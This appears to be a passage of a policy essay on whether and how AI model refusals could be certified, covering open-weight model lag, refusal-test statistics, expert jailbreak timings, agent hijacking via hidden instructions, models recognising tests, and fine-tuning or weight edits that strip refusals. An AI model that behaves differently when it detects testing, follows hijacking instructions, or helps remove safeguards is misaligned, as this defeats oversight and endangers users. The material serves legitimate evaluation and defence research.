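Legislators can deal with most of this by exempting small companies, as the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework largely do. But if hospitals and insurers began to insist on certificates, a start-up would have to buy one even if the law exempted it.

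Exemptions for small companies don't help a rich company that publishes its weights. Such a company can afford the assessment, but its model would fail any test that let the assessor retrain it. Developers retrained the Chinese model Qwen 2 to drop the Communist Party's line, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. Howard notes that retraining Qwen 2 took about 0.03% of the original training time. He concludes that a duty to prove a model safe before release would effectively ban open-weight frontier models. Researchers would lose access to the weights they need to study how models work, and Americans who wanted that access would depend on Chinese models.

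Supporters of certification can accept this consequence for the most dangerous models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body, acknowledges that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that publishing a highly capable open-weight model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If such a model failed certification, that would be an accurate warning about it.

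It would be unfair to penalize a model for failing a refusal test if it is too weak to do serious harm. Assessors should therefore test a model's capabilities before testing how well it refuses. Open-weight developers have other options, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or delaying publication. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

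Lyons would rather rely on companies' own caution, backed by lawsuits. He points out that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public without a government order and gave selected companies access so they could strengthen their defences. That was responsible, but Anthropic's restraint does not bind its competitors.

Developers can face official vetting even without a statute. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes having an agency approve models, partly because he expects the industry to capture its regulators. But he thinks the informal vetting that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension may be worse, since nobody outside the government knew what standard the model had to meet. He wants Congress to set clear criteria that apply only to significant risks.

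### An attacker can use another model

If a certified model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can switch to an open-weight model and train away its refusals, though retraining may not even be necessary. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused UK AISI's requests but complied after a few repeated attempts.

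Cost is no obstacle either. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews leave out open-weight models.

The protection a certified refusal gives therefore depends on how far uncertified models trail certified ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model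 nearly seven months older.

The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models were catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, using its own index, puts the lag for cyber at six to seven months in October 2026. Its overall estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four by May 2026.

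The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models. However, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

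### What a few months can buy

Four to seven months is a useful head start for people who maintain software. They can use the best closed models to find flaws, write fixes and distribute them before attackers have an open-weight model that can find the same flaws. Attackers cannot then exploit those flaws on machines that have installed the fixes.

But many machines do not get updated. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years because replacing it would interrupt their work. A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Better refusals in a closed model would not have prevented this, because an open-weight model could already do it.

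The same few months are less useful in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Four months might be enough to warn laboratories and suppliers about a newly recognised danger, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. AISI cautions that its result applies only to cyber, so the lag for help with biological weapons could be quite different.

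Open-weight models take time to catch up with each new generation of closed models. If refusals held, an attacker who wanted the cyber skills that closed models had in February 2026 would have had to wait until June for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and would then have to wait again for the next advance. Defenders with access to the closed models could stay several months ahead indefinitely. But UK AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

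Certified refusal loses its advantage wherever an uncertified model can already give the same answer, as when weaker models matched the outputs that led to Fable 5's suspension. A certifier trying to prevent harm would therefore focus on requests that no open-weight model can yet fulfil, and revise its tests every few months. A certificate based on last year's questions might reward a developer for withholding answers that anyone could get from a free, downloadable model.

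### Acting on misuse, materials and defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defensive effort into the places where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want companies that host models, open or closed, to monitor accounts and report misuse. An investigator who can see hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps the resulting attack, has much more evidence than a model judging a single question. Outside testers would still attack models, but mainly to warn defenders about what new models make possible.

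Governments can control access to the materials for biological weapons. An attacker needs a laboratory, equipment and reagents as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequences and the buyer's identity, and these checks work equally well whichever model the buyer consulted. Howard adds that many harmful uses of AI, such as theft and making illegal drugs, are already crimes.

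These measures also have gaps. Nobody can monitor a model that an attacker runs on a private computer, and screening DNA orders does not stop someone who already has a dangerous sample. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. The Next Web reports a related disagreement about cyber defence. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

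The hospital's need for time to improve its defences is the best reason to keep refusals as well, since they can delay some attackers. But the hospital will waste much of that time if the best models also refuse to help its security staff, as they did at Hugging Face.

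## Can refusal be measured well enough to certify?

If refusals are worth keeping because they delay attackers, a certifier needs to measure how hard refusals are to bypass. In the simplest test, the tester sends the model a fixed set of dangerous requests, grades the replies and reports the share of requests refused. A certificate could then require a minimum refusal rate, as China does at 95%.

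### Counting refusals

Researchers already share question sets for measuring refusal. HarmBench covers hundreds of harmful behaviours in seven categories, according to SecurityWeek. The categories include chemical weapons, cybercrime, copyright violations and misinformation, so a model could raise its overall score by refusing more requests for copyrighted song lyrics. A certifier concerned with weapons would have to report that category's score separately.

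Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes StrongREJECT, another public set, which uses a language model to judge whether a reply was a refusal and, if it wasn't, how specific and convincing the help was. A vague answer therefore counts less than a working recipe. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures detail by counting the relevant keywords in each reply. Its biology test does not check accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counts against the model. This grading is cautious, but it can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

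The measured refusal rate also depends on the model's settings. OpenAI runs its safety tests without the outer safeguards, which suits a certificate of refusal training. But it runs them at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that covers most use, and tests capabilities at the highest. Its published refusal rate and capability score may therefore come from different settings of the same model. An attacker would look for the setting that combined weak refusals with strong abilities, so a certifier should test refusals at every setting users can choose.

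### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model refuses every request in a test of $n$ trials. If it fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

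For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If it were, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The true failure rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials cannot establish that. To be confident that there is no more than a 1% chance of any of 1,000 attempts succeeding, a certifier would need to show a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean trials. A computer can send that many prompts fairly cheaply, but grading the replies well is harder. If the grader missed a fifth of unsafe replies, 3,000 clean results would provide only as much evidence as 2,400 accurately graded ones.

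Small tests leave much more uncertainty. CAISI's cyber safeguards test has 30 requests, so even a model that refused all of them might still fail up to about 10% of the time. Repeating each request 100 times would produce 3,000 trials but little evidence about how the model handles requests outside the set.

Repeating an attack can greatly change the result of a refusal test. When UK AISI tested four models in 2024, it got harmful replies in 90% to 100% of cases by repeating the same simple attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Those models are now obsolete, but a test that allows only one attempt per question would still overstate the protection against anyone willing to try again.

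### Attackers do not ask at random

The rule of three also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Attackers break this assumption because they reword requests that were refused, keep whatever works and share it with others.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's testers asked a model how to make a lethal mixture, and the model declined. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A test containing only the original question would have recorded a refusal.

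FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, found an even larger gap in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but failed between 98% and 100% of the time in every area under three kinds of attack. The attacks took the attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and the quickest reused a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Testing more direct requests would have made the measured refusal rate more precise without revealing this vulnerability.

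Tests made up of hostile prompts are more informative, but their scores still need careful interpretation. OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra on cyber jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting past the trained refusals within eight tries.

One model can also be far less secure than another with the same average failure rate. Suppose two models each fail 0.1% of the time across 1,000 hostile prompts. The first has a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt, while the second reliably refuses 999 of them and always answers the remaining one. An attacker who finds the prompt that the second model always answers can use it repeatedly and publish it.

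### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from a prompt by measuring how close the model came to answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it will draw out a harmful reply. A model might refuse one prompt a million times in a row and another only 99 times out of 100, but testers who tried each prompt once would probably see two refusals.

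If users send $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, and get one reply to each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Most of this risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. A small test may not contain any of those prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad they will be. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that, among the riskiest prompts, it roughly follows

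$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 gets the model to comply once in a million tries, or $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. The original test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have recorded only refusals.

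Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested Claude models from 2024 with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. When they forecast the single riskiest prompt across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more serious error in a certificate because they would lead people to trust a model too much.

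A tenfold error is large, but a clean result from 900 prompts leaves more uncertainty about how the model will respond to 90,000. Certifiers could use the method to estimate the risk that builds up gradually as a huge number of people use a model. It is less useful against a determined attacker, because Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt and that real prompts would resemble the test prompts. Most of their experiments also measured the chance of a particular phrase or keyword rather than a complete set of usable instructions. These measurements required the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which an outside certifier might have to obtain from the developer.

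### Timing expert attacks

For determined attackers, the effort needed to get past a model's refusals is a more useful measure than its refusal rate. A certifier can measure this effort by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. The certifier gives experts a fixed goal, such as finding a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer a whole class of dangerous requests, and records how long they take.

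UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but a fortyfold increase in effort still matters because many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience for the harder attack.

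That progress was uneven. UK AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, even in the same model, because developers had added their strongest defences for biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the speaker says that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a certifier could not assume that a developer's new, more capable model would resist attack better than its old one.

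In 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in sessions where the model used tools over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A certificate would have had to cover either the version that failed or one that nobody outside OpenAI had properly tested.

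OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the attacks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

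These figures show that skilled testers sometimes needed only hours, rather than months, to get past safeguards. They don't show whether safeguards have improved since 2025, because the seven-hour result was for biology and the newer ones are for cyber. Expert hours may also become a worse measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A certificate should therefore state how much computing power the testers used as well as how long they worked.

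The rule of three can help interpret a red-teaming exercise that finds nothing. Anthropic's tests of its newer classifiers included 1,700 hours without a full success. If testers had a constant chance of success in each hour, that result would be compatible with a rate as high as one success per 570 hours, which ten people could work in less than two weeks. The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, though, because testers learn as they go and one new idea can make all their earlier failures irrelevant.

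The time also depends on the testers' access. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and models with some of their guardrails removed, and let the testers switch off individual defences. An outsider without this help would probably need longer, but thousands of outsiders can try at once, and only one has to succeed.

UK AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards connect such tests to a decision. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence on whether they are sufficient, and plans how to reassess them after release. It then justifies its conclusion that the evidence and the plan are good enough. Under this approach, whether seven hours is a pass depends on which attackers the developer has in mind, since it might be adequate against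 a casual attacker but useless against a well-funded criminal group.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A model may fail to help an attacker because it has learned to refuse or because it doesn't know the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test for both. They would first measure the dangerous abilities of a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and then test the version with its safeguards. The two results lead to different decisions:

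| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe now, but needs better refusals before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous ability** | May be safe on the developer's servers, with restrictions on weights and fine-tuning | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

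Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. Because they had no helpful-only versions of the models, they estimated dangerous knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open requests and kept 39 that a filter classified as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests while o1 complied with between 10% and 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on the multiple-choice questions.

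The knowledge scores help explain why two similar refusal rates can deserve different treatment. Someone who stole o1's weights and removed its refusals would have a more dangerous model than someone who did the same to Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a rate between 10% and 15% on 39 questions amounts to only about four to six replies, which is too few to rank the three models that mostly refused. Bowen and colleagues did not offer the results as a verdict on safety, and they explain in their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), that their limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were arbitrary.

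One objection to requiring a refusal test is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety. If a model can't help anyone build a chemical weapon, there is little reason to test whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal test shows whether the developer's methods will be ready for its next, more capable model. That is a good reason for a developer to test both capability and refusal, but a weaker reason to require both tests for a certificate that covers only the current model.

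Making a helpful-only version also creates a dangerous model that someone might steal. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can control this risk, and they want government testers to have access to helpful-only versions. Some developers would have to build one specially, because they trained the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time.

Certifying refusal training requires testing the trained model with its classifiers switched off, in addition to testing the helpful-only version and the full product. Suppose the helpful-only version gives usable answers to 80 out of 100 dangerous requests, the trained model without classifiers to 10, and the full product to 1. Refusal training has stopped 70 of the answers, and the classifiers another 9. If the helpful-only version could answer only 12, the full product might still score 1, but mostly because the model lacked the knowledge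 to answer.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

In September 2025, CAISI compared how three DeepSeek models and four American ones responded to malicious requests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, when testers used public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

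The announcement was openly political, quoting the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". That is awkward for an agency that might certify foreign models. But the gap was too large to be explained by how it was presented, and FAR.AI's later results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro also suggest that its refusals fail under simple attacks.

CAISI's July 2026 results were less uniform. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones. A label such as "Chinese open-weight model" would therefore be a poor substitute for testing each model in each area.

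This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers their developers had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra safeguards, as someone who downloaded them might. This is a fair way to compare what users face, but some of the American models' advantage may come from classifiers, which CAISI would have to switch off to compare the training itself. CAISI also didn't test Z.ai's own online service, which could behave differently from the downloaded model.

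### Agents and long sessions

GLM-5.2 scored well on single cyber requests despite a serious weakness. CAISI also gave the model 10 agent tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns, that asked it to use tools to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It never refused. Each of the 30 single requests had stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but the agent tasks did not. The model had apparently learned to refuse based more on an attacker's stated intentions than on the work itself.

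Some of those tasks could have been legitimate security work, but a certificate based only on the 30 requests would still have misled buyers about what the model would do. CAISI instead counted the messages each model completed before a refusal or a block stopped it, which shows how much help an attacker gets before then.

Long sessions also give a model more opportunities to fail. If it had a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful step at each of 300 turns, and the turns were independent, it would take at least one in about 26% of sessions. Turns in a real session are not independent, so a tester has to run whole sessions rather than extrapolate from short ones. The tester also has to try jailbreaks over whole sessions. Penligent reports that the ones UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks, and did not appear to reduce the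 model's skill.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, both when it acts as an agent and when only the wider context reveals the danger. These are the right things to measure, but the results come from OpenAI's own tests.

An agent can also do harm when its user is honest. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. According to CAISI, the agent might then steal the user's data or run malicious code, for example. In the 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. A certificate that covered only dangerous requests from users would miss this weakness.

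CAISI's hijacking tests also show why a certifier can't rely on known attacks. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searched for attacks suited to each model. The system needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the closed American ones. CAISI had already advised testers to adapt their attacks, because red-teaming can find new weaknesses after a developer has fixed the old ones.

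CAISI plotted the attackers' success against the number of attacks they had tried, and repeated the search five times to see how much the results depended on luck. Certifiers could report refusals the same way. A buyer would learn more from a curve showing, for example, that a model failed in 2% of searches after 10 attempts and 40% after 1,000 than from a single refusal rate. But CAISI's search covered only one hijacking task, so a certificate would need a much broader set of tasks.

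### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which isn't always true. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could detect only what a model wrote down, so it may have missed other cases.

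In October 2026 the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 tests of how it behaved as an agent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, and that Fangcun warned it might behave differently in normal use. Most of the tests measured whether the model stayed under human control, so they don't show how often it would refuse a request about weapons. OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

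A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials but recognises 90% of them as tests. If its behaviour in the recognised trials reveals nothing about ordinary use, only 300 trials count as evidence, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the certifier learns how the model behaves when tested and very little else, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

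The error may sometimes make a model look less safe than it is. A model that recognises a simulated computer network might help to attack it because no real victim exists, but refuse to attack a real one. The error may also be smaller for simple requests than for agent tasks, since a blunt question about nerve gas looks much the same whether a tester or a terrorist asks it. A certifier still can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out.

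Testers can make their tasks more realistic and check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a test. They can also use requests from real users, with personal details removed, as OpenAI does for some of its safety tests. But genuine attempts to build biological weapons are rare among these requests, so testers still have to simulate attackers for the most dangerous ones.

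## Does refusal survive further training?

Jailbreaks don't change a model's weights, but further training does. A model that withstood weeks of hostile prompts may lose most of its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning. A certificate stating that refusal persists has to specify which kind of further training it covers, such as a law firm fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's own service or an attacker retraining a downloaded open-weight model.

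### Why refusal is fragile

Each token (a word or part of a word) in a model's reply depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Even a model with no safety training looked much safer when the researchers began its reply with a refusal. Further training that changes how a model opens its replies can therefore undo much of its refusal training.

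A model can begin its reply with a refusal and still produce harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-writing model on harmful examples, gave it 110 harmful requests and measured how likely it was to begin each reply with a refusal. The probability was above 90% for 32 requests, but for 22 of those the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A tester who graded only the opening words would have recorded those 22 replies as refusals.

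Refusal also depends on a fairly simple feature inside the model. The numbers a model computes while processing text can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in this space largely controlled refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

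Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to remove the refusal feature. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that the edit takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that edited copies of almost every popular model appear within days of its release. Later studies have found that refusal in newer models occupies several related directions, which makes it harder to remove.

Fine-tuning damages the same structure. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on just 10 harmful examples. As training went on, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less strongly, and the directions themselves moved. The researchers also calculated how much of each update's effect fell along the refusal directions:

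$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert \Delta h_{\text{refusal}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the change that a training update makes to the model's internal representation of a harmful request, and $\Delta h_{\text{refusal}}$ is the part of that change along the refusal directions. If the whole change has length 10 and the refusal part has length 6, the interference is 0.6. Interference rose sharply during training, as did the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

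Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its ability to recognise them. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models until they complied with at least 97% of harmful requests on one test. They then trained simple detectors on the models' internal numbers. Given one harmful request and one harmless one, a detector could still pick out the harmful one more than 97% of the time.

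Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo refusal in practice. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, overcame its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusal, but less.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but more recent small models have the same weakness. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five of them on 300 harmful examples. On tests of harmful code, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, at least in part, rose from an average of 52% to 95%. These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so we cannot infer from these results how a frontier model would respond.

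Keeping harmful examples about a subject out of the training data also did little to protect refusals on that subject. In one of the models, harmful examples on general topics damaged refusals about code more than harmful examples about code did. A company that screened its customers' training data only for hacking would have let the most damaging set through.

### Training against a simulated attacker

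If ordinary refusal training is so easy to undo, a developer can try to make the refusals resist later training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer repeatedly attacks its own model and corrects it:

1. The developer starts with a model that already refuses dangerous requests.
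2. In the inner stage, it simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.
3. It measures how unsafe the attacked version has become.
4. In the outer stage, it returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would do less damage. It also penalises any loss of ordinary ability.
5. It repeats the process with other simulated attacks, for 100 rounds in the refusal experiment.

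In mathematical form, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

The attack $a$ turns the weights $\theta$ into $a(\theta)$. The first term is the average safety loss after an attack, and the second is the loss of ordinary ability before any attack. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much ability the developer will give up for resistance. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

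The choice of safety loss mattered in Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments on weapons knowledge. They first used a loss meant to make the attacker's training go badly, but the model learned to block only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. A different loss, which pushed the attacked model towards random guessing, eventually hindered the attacker at every simulated step.

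The refusal results were modest. Tamirisa and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 61.7% after tampering, compared with over 77% for the other methods. Their results table gives slightly different figures: 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% to 84.8% for the others, which average 77.5%. The fairest comparison is with ordinary refusal training on the same model, Llama-3-8B, which had the 72.5% rate. TAR's 63.9% is less than nine percentage points lower, and the attacker still succeeded on most requests. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

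TAR did much better at suppressing knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant biology, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. After up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other methods. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by about 10 points, and it was less reliable against types of fine-tuning that were not included in its training.

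In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first published in December 2024, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an older defence, RepNoise. According to the summary in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), repeating an attack with different random seeds was enough to overturn some of the original conclusions, and so was changing the training software, schedule, prompt format or data.

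A random seed determines, among other things, the order of a model's training examples. Suppose an attack works with only one seed in ten. A tester who tries three seeds has a 73% chance of missing it, since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. An attacker who tries 20 has an 88% chance of success. An average over seeds would hide this, so a certificate should report the worst result and the number of attempts.

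### When the attacker trains for longer

An attacker can also continue training the model. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning, 12 of them from 2025 or later, and found two strategies. "Anchoring" is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" lets the model learn it but is meant to ruin the model's general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

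All 15 defences are designed for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. Once the developer has published the weights, a real attacker can exceed those limits. The developer cannot solve this by training the defence for longer, because the attacker sees the finished model before deciding how much training to do.

To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps), and repeated this attack at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. At 21 points during training, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts it had not trained on and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to someone with harmful aims. They also measured general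 ability with 600 ordinary questions.

All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they had started with, and the average increase was 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. The defences had made almost no difference by then. A few other runs at the same learning rate show how much the results varied:

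| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The first attack succeeded completely, making the model both more harmful and more capable. The third also produced a harmful model, but one that had lost nearly half of its general ability. Self-destructing defences aim for that result, although VAA is an anchoring method. Only the last defence withstood its attack. But the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664, so this defence had already removed much of the model's ability before the attack began, and few developers would want to release a model weakened that much.

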